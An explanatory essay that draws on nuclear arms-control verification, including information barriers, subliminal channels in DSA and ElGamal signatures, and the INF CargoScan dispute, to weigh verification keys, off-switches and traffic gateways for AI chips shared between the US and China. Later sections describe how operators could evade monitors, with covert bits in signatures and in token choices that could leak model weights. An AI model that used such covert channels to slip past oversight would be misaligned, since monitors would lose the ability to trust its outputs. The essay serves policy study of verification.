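American and Soviet officials worked for decades on a similar problem. Each side wanted to put equipment on the other's territory to check that it was keeping an agreement, but distrusted the equipment it was asked to accept. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Washington at first saw a promise to disarm without adequate controls as an empty gesture, while Moscow saw attempts to check military activity without disarmament as a form of espionage.

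In 1963 this disagreement helped to defeat a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites seven times a year. Moscow offered no more than three inspections. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Later negotiators got further, partly because engineers had found ways to make a device acceptable both to the country relying on its readings and to the country hosting it.

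### One detector, two doubts

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle a nuclear warhead, and an inspector has to confirm that a closed container holds one. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can recognise, but a full measurement would also reveal secret details of the weapon's design. Sharing those details with an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons could also break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

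Engineers deal with this by putting an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, defines it as technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspectors while helping them assess the host's declaration accurately. Typically a computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria, such as whether plutonium is present and whether it exceeds a certain amount. The inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail.

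The inspector needs to be sure that the green light depends on what is in the container, and not on a hidden timer or the host's remote control, which arms controllers call "authentication". The host needs to be sure that the equipment is safe to use beside a warhead and neither stores nor transmits the measurement, which is called "certification".

Monitoring equipment that reassures one side tends to alarm the other. The inspector would like to bring his own detector and examine it afterwards, but its memory might then contain the host's secrets. The host would rather supply the detector and keep it, but then the inspector has only the host's word that it works. Repairs are also a risk, because a technician who opens a faulty unit might find out what it has measured. American designers therefore tried to keep the specialised software as simple as possible and to use commercial parts where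 they could. They also looked for hidden data paths and maintenance modes that might let information out.

### A signature that carried a message

Some monitoring equipment has to run for years with no inspector present. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for about two decades, starting with seismometers that would monitor a test ban. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes the design. Engineers would fit the instruments into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The package would be so solid that the seismometers would probably detect any attempt to tamper with it.

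The readings had to pass through the host country on their way out. The inspecting country needed proof that the host had not altered them, and the host needed to read every message to check that it contained only seismic data. Ordinary encryption would protect the readings but prevent the host from reading them.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the solution with an example. The sensor takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits. A 64-bit message invented by the host has one chance in 2^16, or 65,536, of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, the host can't have it in advance, because he could then forge messages. He has to forward each message unread and check it later. With public-key cryptography, the host holds a key that only decrypts, so he can read each message before forwarding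 it but can't forge one.

A host caught breaking the treaty could still claim the message was forged, perhaps because the official in charge of the signatures had defected. The package therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. Each side also suspected the other of building hidden functions into the equipment, so one side would make several devices and the other would choose some to take apart.

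Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) went further by chaining two or more authentication channels, one from each participant. Each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the participants collude, and none of them can weaken the others' confidence by acting alone. This is probably the closest precedent for a key that Washington and Beijing would share. But Simmons assumed that the sensor was sound and that cheaters would attack only the data, so his method does not protect against a seismometer that measures wrongly.

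He had meanwhile found a flaw in a related plan. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to show Moscow how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Anderson gives the number of missiles as 100. Giant trucks would move the missiles between silos at random, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report a single bit, missile or no missile, and sign it so that the Americans could not forge it. The reports would pass through an American facility on their way to Moscow.

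Simmons realised that the signature could also carry hidden information, and he called this a subliminal channel. In his simplest version, the sensor has two secret encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text under the host's key. The sensor uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message to the text he expected, so he has no reason to suspect that the sensor chose between two keys. Moscow knows both keys, so it encrypts the text with each and sees which result matches what the sensor sent.

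Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. The early channels could carry only a couple of bits, but a sensor that hid two bits in each report could send all ten in five reports.

Later signature schemes left more room. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American standard of the 1990s, the signer picks a new random number *k* for each signature and computes

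*r = (g^k mod p) mod q*

where *g*, *p* and *q* are public. The number *r* is half of the signature. Almost any *k* gives a valid signature, so a dishonest sensor can try one after another until ten agreed bits of *r* spell out the number of its silo. This takes about a thousand tries, according to Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, in *The Newton Channel*, and the host sees an ordinary valid signature.

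If Moscow also knows the sensor's signing key, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. In the related ElGamal scheme, the two parts of a signature, *x* and *y*, fit the message *m* through the equation

*m = ux + ky (mod p − 1)*

where *u* is the signing key. The sensor uses the hidden message itself as *k*. The host knows neither *u* nor *k* and can't recover them, but Moscow knows *u* and works out *k = (m − ux)/y*. A package that generated its own key and never revealed it would close this wide channel, unless the builder had rigged the key generator. The slower method of trying many values of *k* would still work, because the receiver doesn't need the signing key for it.

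Parts of this history are doubtful. In *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, Schmeh (2018) could not work out from Simmons's account how the original attack worked. One of his readers also noted that the SALT II treaty did not require such a cut in Minuteman missiles, so Simmons may have confused them with the later MX. According to Schmeh, the NSA accepted the attack in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, and Simmons blamed the plan's end on its high cost, not the flaw. The mathematics does not depend on this history, and any device that signs reports with DSA can hide bits this way.

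### Closing the channel

Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme with no random choice, such as RSA. If each message has only one valid signature, the sensor can't hide information by varying the signature. Some modern versions of RSA add random padding, which would reopen the channel. With DSA, making the sensor choose *k* by a fixed rule would not be enough, because the host can't check that the sensor followed the rule without the signing key.

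*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes a method that gives the host a more active part. The sensor proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the inspecting country, and all communication between them passes through the host. The sensor first sends a number on which its later answers will depend. The host multiplies it by a random number he chooses, which destroys anything hidden in its digits, and later adjusts the sensor's answer to match. The inspecting country's test still works because it checks how the numbers relate to each other, and the host can't fake an answer without the sensor's secret.

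The questions could also carry hidden instructions to the sensor, so the host scrambles them too. He must commit to the scrambling before he sees the questions, so he can't choose questions that suit him. The sensor could still send one bit by making the exchange fail, but the host would notice.

The method's proof convinces only whoever asked the questions, and only once, so it can't later convince an international court. Desmedt also offered a version that produces lasting signatures, but admitted it was less practical. In both versions, the sensor could hide a little information in its public key when first publishing it. Signals can also be hidden in the timing of messages, and these need separate treatment.

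### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, tested monitoring equipment in daily use. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each country keep inspectors at the gate of a missile plant in the other, an arrangement called portal monitoring. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors to Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The two missiles looked much alike from outside, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*.

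The two sides brought very different equipment. The Americans had 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and an infrared scanner that measured each vehicle and sent the figures to a computer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The Soviets had four cameras at Magna and measured vehicles with a long, black-and-white striped pole. American officials inspected the Soviets' prefabricated buildings at the airport before sending them to the site.

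The hardest device to agree on was CargoScan, an American X-ray machine that measured a missile's second stage inside a closed railway car. Soviet engineers built its foundation, rail spur and shielding wall. In December 1989, a year and a half after inspections began, the two governments signed a memorandum on its requirements and installation. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready.

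The Soviets didn't agree, and in February they objected to storing data on magnetic tape, to the procedures for running the machine jointly, and to the X-ray safety rules. On 1 March a railway car carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and the car sat under American observation for eight days. On the evening of 9 March they moved it out, and two more missile cars left without a scan that day. Peterson had the first car's canister opened, as the treaty allowed, so that his inspectors could look inside.

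U.S. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called the dispute narrow and technical but believed the protest to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. The White House feared that conservative critics would use the dispute against the arms treaties it hoped to sign that year. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could measure. By the end of March it was scanning missiles. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes the episode as a rare low point in a cooperative arrangement.

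The Americans had authenticated CargoScan, but the Soviets had not certified it. The Soviet objection to magnetic tape was understandable. Although CargoScan was meant to check for a banned missile, nearly all its records would have been of current Soviet missiles that the treaty allowed. The dispute took only a month to settle, probably because both governments wanted the treaty to work and the inspectors could simply open the canister instead. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all their declared INF missiles, and portal monitoring could continue for another ten years, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

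### Instruments that outlived the politics

The Trilateral Initiative tried to apply the information barrier to nuclear material itself. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched it in 1996 so that the agency could check plutonium and other weapons material removed from the two countries' defence programmes, some of it still in classified forms. From December 1997, experts from all three parties developed a set of instruments that combined gamma-ray and neutron detectors, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. The agency's inspectors could not test the instruments on the secret material, so the experts had to design them to be calibrated and authenticated with unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the classified material.

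Neither country had legally committed to using the system, Shea noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). American and Russian ministers met the agency's director general in Vienna that September to review progress (IAEA, 2001), but within a year new administrations in both countries had decided to end the work. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argued that the initiative had shown the agency could verify even classified material without access to sensitive information, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. Scientists continued working on the main instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but by then no agreement provided for its use.

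Britain and Norway began working on the same problem in 2007, an unusual partnership because Norway has no nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, and British officials played inspectors from a state without any. The two countries had jointly built an information barrier to check the mock weapon, which contained radioactive cobalt. A second exercise in Britain in 2010 examined how far a host could let inspectors into a sensitive site. Joint development let both countries see each design choice as engineers made it, but neither had a real secret to lose because the weapon was a mock-up.

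### Choosing the device at random

Even with joint design, the host could have altered the unit it brings to the inspection. The usual solution is to build several identical units and let the inspector choose. If the host supplies ten, for example, the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and three others to take home and dismantle. The unit that measures the warhead stays with the host because it may hold secret information, but the host can release the other three because they have never been near a warhead.

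If inspectors always recognise an altered unit when they dismantle it, the host's chances are:

| Altered units out of ten | Altered unit measures the warhead and the inspector finds nothing | Inspector finds an altered unit at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |

The host's best option is to alter two or three units, and even then it is several times as likely to be caught as to succeed. The host can use the same method for certification, by choosing some units to take apart. As with sampling chips, random choice doesn't help if the flaw is in the design all the units share.

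Between inspections, the two sides lock the chosen unit in a container with both their seals on it, so neither can open it without breaking the other's seal.

Some designers have also tried using electronics too simple and too old to hide anything in. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described a radiation detector with an information barrier built around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 came out in 1975, when nobody had a reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection. It has only a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped them all. An inspector can also buy old 6502s from many sellers, which makes it hard for a host to supply doctored copies.

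The host may also want to look at the data before they leave the building. *Novel Authentication* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, developed at an American government laboratory to monitor warheads. It checks that data come from genuine monitoring equipment and signs them before the host sees them. The host then reviews the data and forwards them to the inspector, who can tell from the signature whether the host has changed them.

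### Signed data from test-ban stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its monitoring network is the largest example of signed treaty data. The network's plan includes 321 stations around the world, usually run by the host country, that listen for explosions or sample the air for radioactive traces. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures, which every treaty member can check, at all critical stations.

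Engineers then had to manage the keys. Sandia's *Data surety demonstrations* (1998) covered keys for both the data a station sends and the commands it receives. Commands also need protection because a forged one might change a station's settings and make it miss an explosion. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a test in which a station replaced its pair of keys on command and handed over the new public key. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the international data centre as a potential single point of failure, a weakness that signatures at each station can't fix.

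### How much of this works for AI chips?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker finds nuclear weapons a useful comparison for AI. In both cases, inspectors have to monitor companies as well as governments, protect secrets, catch well-funded cheats and track dual-use items across a whole country. The main difference he saw was that governments gave AI security a relatively low priority and were less willing to accept costly checks, though he thought this might change.

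*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more doubtful, because arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. That is a strong objection to a treaty about what a model may do. It matters less for a limit on computing power, since inspectors can count chips and measure their electricity supply.

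The equipment is harder to compare because AI chips are far more complex. An information barrier can run on a processor with a few thousand transistors, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Engineers can avoid some of this gap by applying arms control methods only to the guarantee processor, which could be simple and open. Inspectors from both countries could take samples home before installation. Once installed, the processor would sit beside a customer's data and hold secret keys, so its owner would object to giving it up, just as a host would refuse to hand over a detector that had measured a warhead.

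The large number of AI chips makes sampling easier but almost everything else harder. Taking home three detectors out of ten uses up 30 per cent of the stock, while taking one chip in a thousand uses up only 0.1 per cent. But nobody can watch a million accelerators the way two technicians can watch one X-ray machine at a factory gate.

A detector can also sit in sealed storage between inspections at no cost to its owner, but an accelerator earns money around the clock, and its operator has to cool, repair and sometimes replace it. The buried seismometer is a better precedent because it runs continuously on a rival's territory, generates its own key and signs the data it sends. But the host had little reason to touch the seismometer except to cheat, so any disturbance was suspicious, whereas most disturbances in a data centre would be ordinary maintenance.

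Development time may be the most serious mismatch. The Trilateral experts began work on their instruments in 1997 and demonstrated the main one in 2009. New accelerators come out so quickly that a review on that timescale would certify an obsolete chip. The two governments could avoid starting again with each generation if they agreed early enough on a guarantee processor that stayed the same from one to the next. This supports Baker's recommendation to set up an initial, incomplete verification system, whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will.

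A failure would also be much more disruptive with AI chips than it was in arms control. When the two sides could not agree whether CargoScan was ready, they held up one railway car for eight days and then opened the canister by hand. None of the arms control devices could disable the missile or plutonium it measured. If a chip can't run without its guarantee processor, a dispute over whether that processor is sound could stop a data centre.

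## Would keys that only verify be easier to accept than keys that restrict?

Verification-only keys ought to be easier to accept, because a government that can only check its rival's chips cannot switch them off. This holds only if the checking government has no part in signing firmware. Whoever can sign a chip's firmware can issue an update with restrictions that stop the chip from working. If Washington and Beijing shared "verification keys" that could also approve firmware, they would be sharing enforcement keys.

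### Keeping reports apart from updates

The simplest design uses two unrelated keys. The chip signs its reports with its own attestation key, while the maker, or the government of the country where the chip runs, holds a different key for signing firmware. The rival government gets only the public half of the attestation key.

The rival can't add restrictions under this design, but the holder of the firmware key can still change what the chip reports. The rival would notice the change, because each report includes a hash of the firmware, but it would not know what the change did until its reviewers had read the new code. Beijing would face this problem every time Nvidia patched a flaw in American chips. The two governments could agree to treat reports from unreviewed firmware as provisional for, say, 60 days. Nvidia could then patch at once without giving Beijing the advance notice of vulnerabilities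 that the House wants to penalise. However, a government could cheat by issuing "urgent" patches, each of which could make its chips' reports unreliable for 60 days.

The code that measures the firmware is itself firmware, so a malicious version could report the hash of an honest one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, suggests taking sample chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the first start-up code. The two sides could also produce the reference hashes together by simulating an honest start-up on hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other.

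Separate keys would do little to reassure Beijing about Nvidia chips in China, because Beijing fears the firmware key, which Nvidia would still hold. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke a maker's signing authority and give it to someone else. If each government signed firmware for the chips on its own soil, neither could sabotage the other through an update. But Beijing could then remove the reporting functions from Nvidia's chips, and Washington could see the reports change or stop but not prevent it.

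Another design lets the rival see licences without being able to refuse them. A few of the owner country's chips would issue operating licences to all its other chips, and the rival would monitor every message to and from the licensing chips. Washington could not stop Beijing from licensing its accelerators, but it would notice if Beijing licensed a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues see sabotage as a remaining danger, since destroying the licensing chips would stop all the others, and suggest keeping spares in highly secure places.

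The rival could also sign a receipt for each report, so that neither side could later dispute what a chip had reported. This is harmless as long as the chip works the same with or without the receipt. But to stop owners from deleting awkward reports, Baker and colleagues also describe chips that lose some functions if no receipt arrives in time, which makes the receipt an operating licence.

The strongest protection would be a permanent layer of firmware that rejected any update containing a kill switch. This was part of the original flexHEG idea, but Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not include it. Engineers would have to define "kill switch" and "phoning home" in a formal language, then write the permanent layer without mistakes. Apple has shipped chips with flaws in their start-up code that no update could fix. The governments that set the rules might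 also refuse to bind themselves in this way. Petrie and colleagues therefore recommend never forcing an update and using the chips only for verification, perhaps along with commitments that owners make for a fixed period.

### What the checker still learns

A verification key can harm its owner's rival without stopping any chips, because it reveals information about them. Most obviously, a landmark server close to a data centre could locate the chips there very precisely. If each chip also reports a unique identifier, the checker can compare it with sales records and work out who resold the chip. Over several years, the reports would show how many accelerators each site had and how fast the site was growing.

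Reports on workloads could reveal even more. The fullest evidence that a training run stayed within a limit is a detailed log that includes snapshots of the model taken during the run, and a government that received those snapshots would have a copy of the model.

Reports can also be false. If Washington certified the attestation keys of American chips, it could certify a key held by an ordinary computer. That computer could then report as an idle accelerator while the real accelerator worked at a hidden site. To prevent this, Beijing would need its own evidence from the factory that every certified key was inside a real chip. A maker that kept copies of its chips' private keys could also forge a report showing that its rival had broken the rules. Even accurate reports could carry hidden information in their signatures, as Simmons found with the missile sensors.

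Petrie and colleagues would reduce the leakage by having chips combine their evidence before anything leaves the data centre. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, showing how much computation had gone into it. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 units to a result, the next receipt would show 9. The rival would see only the final receipt, which could show just that the total was less than 10. To verify its location, a chip could contact landmark servers anonymously, work out its own position and report only that it was inside a permitted area. A similar method could test a model for dangerous abilities without showing the questions to the developer or the model to the examiner.

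These methods have limits. Answers that each reveal almost nothing can reveal a lot together. If the rival could choose a new threshold for each question, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow a secret figure to one of 1,024 ranges, so the treaty would have to fix the questions in advance. Chips can check only precise claims, and "this model is safe" is too vague. Petrie and colleagues suggest that for such claims, a representative of the rival could read the logs in a supervised room and leave with only what he could remember. A developer could also train several models below the limit and combine them into one larger system without making any receipt false.

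At first, the chips' physical protection would not be good enough to do without inspectors, who need a register of each chip's owner and location. Privacy technology can therefore hide what a chip computes much better than where the chip is. Location was one of Beijing's main complaints about the H20.

### Verification, rules and licences compared

Aarne and Petrie distinguish three ways of using governed chips. In a verification regime, chips can do anything, but their owners must prove they kept to the agreed limits. In a ruleset regime, every chip blocks forbidden work under the same rules, which the participating governments can change only together. Under discretionary licences, an authority can restrict particular chips or owners. Aarne and Petrie treat licences mainly as an addition to the other two regimes, so parts of the last column of the table below extend their reasoning.

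| | Verification | Shared ruleset | Discretionary licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope for abuse | Low. Owners know what they are reporting and can refuse. | Moderate. Every government must sign a new rule, but any of them can block its repeal. | High. The authority can single out one owner, unless a licence from any one of several governments is enough. |
| After one side leaves | All chips can do forbidden work the same day. | The side that leaves has to build ungoverned chips or break into governed ones, which gives the other time to react. | As fast as verification if each government licenses its own chips. If both must sign, chips stop when their licences run out. |
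| One side secretly escapes the limits | The other side can drop its own limits as soon as it finds out. | The other side's chips remain bound, and freeing them takes the cheat's signature. | As with a ruleset, and the cheat can also refuse licences. |
| Chips reported missing | They work without limits at a hidden site. | They still refuse forbidden work unless someone breaks their protection. | The authority stops renewing their licences. |

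The last row describes what Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem, in which a country reports working chips as lost and moves them to a hidden site. Suppose a country has 4 million governed chips, each as fast as an H100, and 1 per cent really fail or disappear each year. If its government reported 2 per cent, it could divert 40,000 chips a year. After three years it would have 120,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about four months.

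The remedy is to make real losses rare and easy to prove. Aarne and Petrie would send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction and have every device log when it was switched off, so that inspectors could ask for an explanation. Licences would go further by disabling the lost chips, and a government whose chips had really disappeared might welcome this to restore confidence. But it would have to accept a licensing system for all its other chips.

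### Is verification more stable?

Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably last longer than a shared ruleset, although it is easier to leave, because cheating would bring less of an advantage. If Beijing found a way round the rules built into its chips, American chips would keep obeying those rules until American engineers found a way round them too, and Beijing could build up a lead in the meantime. Under a verification agreement, Washington could respond the day it discovered the violation, because nothing in its own chips would stop it. In the payoff model, this keeps the cheater's chance of winning closer to one half than it would be under a shared ruleset.

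A firmware flaw would widen the difference, because one bug could free millions of chips at once, while opening them one by one is slow. The government that found the bug could then use its veto to keep its rival under the old rules, which is the danger described earlier with joint signing.

The first argument against verification is the computing power it leaves unrestricted, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". If the agreement collapsed, both governments could immediately use every chip they had for the work they had promised not to do. On paper, the whole American stock could repeat Grok 4's training run in less than a day. Even if no developer could combine all those chips, a race that began this way would leave little time for diplomacy. Aarne and Petrie accept that verification would fail if a few hours of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage, but in April 2025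 they did not find that plausible.

Verification also depends on someone being willing to punish violations. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to suspicious findings, ranging from requests for clarification to more intrusive checks, temporary data centre pauses and partial penalties. Each is a political decision that a government could put off to protect a trade deal or a summit. Aarne and Petrie mention blocking further chip sales as a punishment, but Washington has little left to block because Nvidia legally sells almost nothing to China's data centres.

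The overhang also affects the two countries differently. If a verification agreement collapsed, Washington would return to the race with several times Beijing's computing power. The weaker side therefore has more to gain from rules that its rival can't drop overnight. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that binding rules could give states that are falling behind a lasting say over AI. But Beijing has also complained the most loudly about remote control of chips. It would have to choose between an agreement that Washington could leave in a day and one that put an American signature in its own computers.

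Starting small would avoid some of this. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting verifiable chips first in the data centres that train the most powerful models, or using a few only to test finished models. Each side could publish results voluntarily, without a treaty. This would not rule out secret training elsewhere, but it would give both governments some experience with the equipment before either relied on it.

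### Checking without a key in the chip

Some methods monitor accelerators from outside, so they would work on existing chips, including Huawei's, and Beijing would not need to accept a foreign key inside an Ascend. Baker and colleagues also see a security advantage, because a separate monitoring device, unlike a commercial accelerator, can be simple and built only for security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If governments relied on features inside the accelerator and those proved flawed, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

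Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all traffic and sends the rival only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. The rival later picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work to check that the output is the same. With 3,200 random checks, the rival would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in 1,000, however much traffic there was.

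Neither government has to trust a processor made by the other. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the cables, so the operator can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else goes to the rival. The gateway also overwrites parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message. It fills some of them with random numbers that both sides help generate, each committing to its contribution before seeing the other's. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.

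The rival also needs somewhere to re-run the work. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" in which the rival supplies and runs the computers, while the owner of the data controls the building. The owner would block radio signals and make sure nobody left with a storage device. American officials could then run a Chinese model on American machines but take away only the result of the test.

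*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The choice of chips makes it harder. To check work done on Ascends, American inspectors would have to use Ascends they distrusted, convert the code for other chips or imitate an Ascend in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as running it.

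Re-running samples also supports what both studies call compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, inspectors check parts of it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 30 days and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of their time. About 2.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for less than 1 per cent of Grok 4's training run. This margin becomes less safe over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation.

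On-site inspectors could count the chips, check seals and look for unregistered cables. Electricity meters could show whether the chips were busier than the register claimed, but neither inspectors nor meters would show what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues also recommend staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which governments could set up sooner than any new device. The value of these measures depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and employees in China would take a great risk by talking to American inspectors.

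### What engineers have built and measured

Engineers have built parts of these systems but have not yet built a complete one. The British government's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used existing secure hardware to keep the details of AI safety tests confidential. Developers have also released open-source software that produces a limited kind of signed certificate for AI work.

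Monitoring devices are at a similar stage. According to Cankaya and colleagues, an earlier team removed hidden messages from network traffic at 100 gigabits a second, a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya's team has only simulated its own complete design, which handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

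The most useful measurement is of how much an operator could smuggle out in ordinary AI output. Because of small rounding differences, a second run of a model may not match the first exactly, so the checker has to tolerate some deviation. An operator can exploit this tolerance by choosing between equally plausible words to spell out a secret. Rinberg and others measured this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open Chinese model. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits can escape with each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces. Without any check, the theoretical maximum is about 17 bits per token.

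Even at 0.1 bits a token, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At 17 bits a token, it would take about 20 minutes. Both figures are worst cases, because they assume that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Faked hardware failures would leak far less, about 1,000 bits a day, or some 125 characters.

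Software that gives exactly the same result every time would close most of the larger leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such software for one of its leading models in 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed, so it has already done some of the work that a monitoring agreement would need.

The gateway would still miss forbidden work that stayed inside the data centre. An operator could train a secret model there, use it to solve a problem and send out only a short answer. Cankaya and colleagues say that catching this would need further checks, such as monitoring the links between servers. Baker and colleagues put the traffic on those links at around 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so a monitor could keep only samples. The links between chips are much faster, and some use proprietary technology. An undeclared data centre would have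 no monitors.

Monitoring from outside would also cause a problem in the United States that a key in the chip would not. The gateway works best where a data centre has just decrypted its customers' traffic, so American cloud companies would have to let the Chinese-supplied processor that computes the hashes read their customers' data. They would rely on their control of the processor's only outgoing cable to keep the contents from Beijing. They could instead leave the traffic encrypted and later hand over the decryption keys for the records that inspectors chose, but they would then have to store every key along with the data.

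## Would the power to switch off a rival's chips deter attack or invite it?

A shared enforcement key would let the United States and China each disable chips the other relied on. Some researchers think this could deter attack, since neither government would want to start a conflict that might shut down its own computers. In a crisis, though, each might be tempted to disable the other's chips first. The outcome depends mostly on whether one side's chips would stop working before the other's and on how much each country relies on them.

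### Stopping a chip from the other side of the world

A government could stop a distant chip by sending it a command or by withholding a permission it needs. A command works at once, but only if it reaches the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie rejects commands because they can't reliably reach chips that are in unknown places, shielded and offline. His design instead relies on operating licences, which small security blocks spread through each chip would check.

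If chips have to stay in contact with outside systems, cutting that contact could stop them almost as fast as a shutdown command. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, which stops any chip that can't confirm it is near an authorised landmark server. Whoever ran the servers could turn them off, and nearby chips would lock at their next check.

Withholding a licence takes effect only when the current one runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't interrupt work. An operator who expected a cut-off could delay it by running the chips slowly to stretch the remaining allowance. But the allowance goes back to zero whenever a chip restarts, so a government that refused new licences and then sabotaged a data centre's electricity supply could stop the chips there the same day.

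The owner would find the switch hard to remove. Each block sits beside the circuits it controls, which do small jobs such as adding numbers or routing data. Someone editing the finished chip with an ion beam would have to disable most of the blocks one by one without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie would also give some blocks different cryptography, and a few none at all, so that one mathematical discovery could not unlock the whole chip. However, he mainly considers a secret billion-dollar project with no state behind it. The adversary here would be a government with its own chip designers and factories, which he treats as a more ambitious case.

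The embedded off-switch exists only as a design. Petrie expects chipmakers would need years to build it into a product. A flaw in the blocks could also stop chips that have valid licences. Petrie earlier proposed a version that uses firmware and the security hardware already on chips, which would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat with a physical attack on a single weak point.

### A milder form of sabotage

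Aarne and Petrie think this power could be useful in what they call a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. They don't expect either side to use the veto regularly, but think it would give a country that was falling behind leverage in negotiations to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They describe the arrangement as a "less explosive" variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

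Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons fast enough to make its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with covert interference or cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. If both sides expect this, neither should attempt such a project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against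 Iran's nuclear programme.

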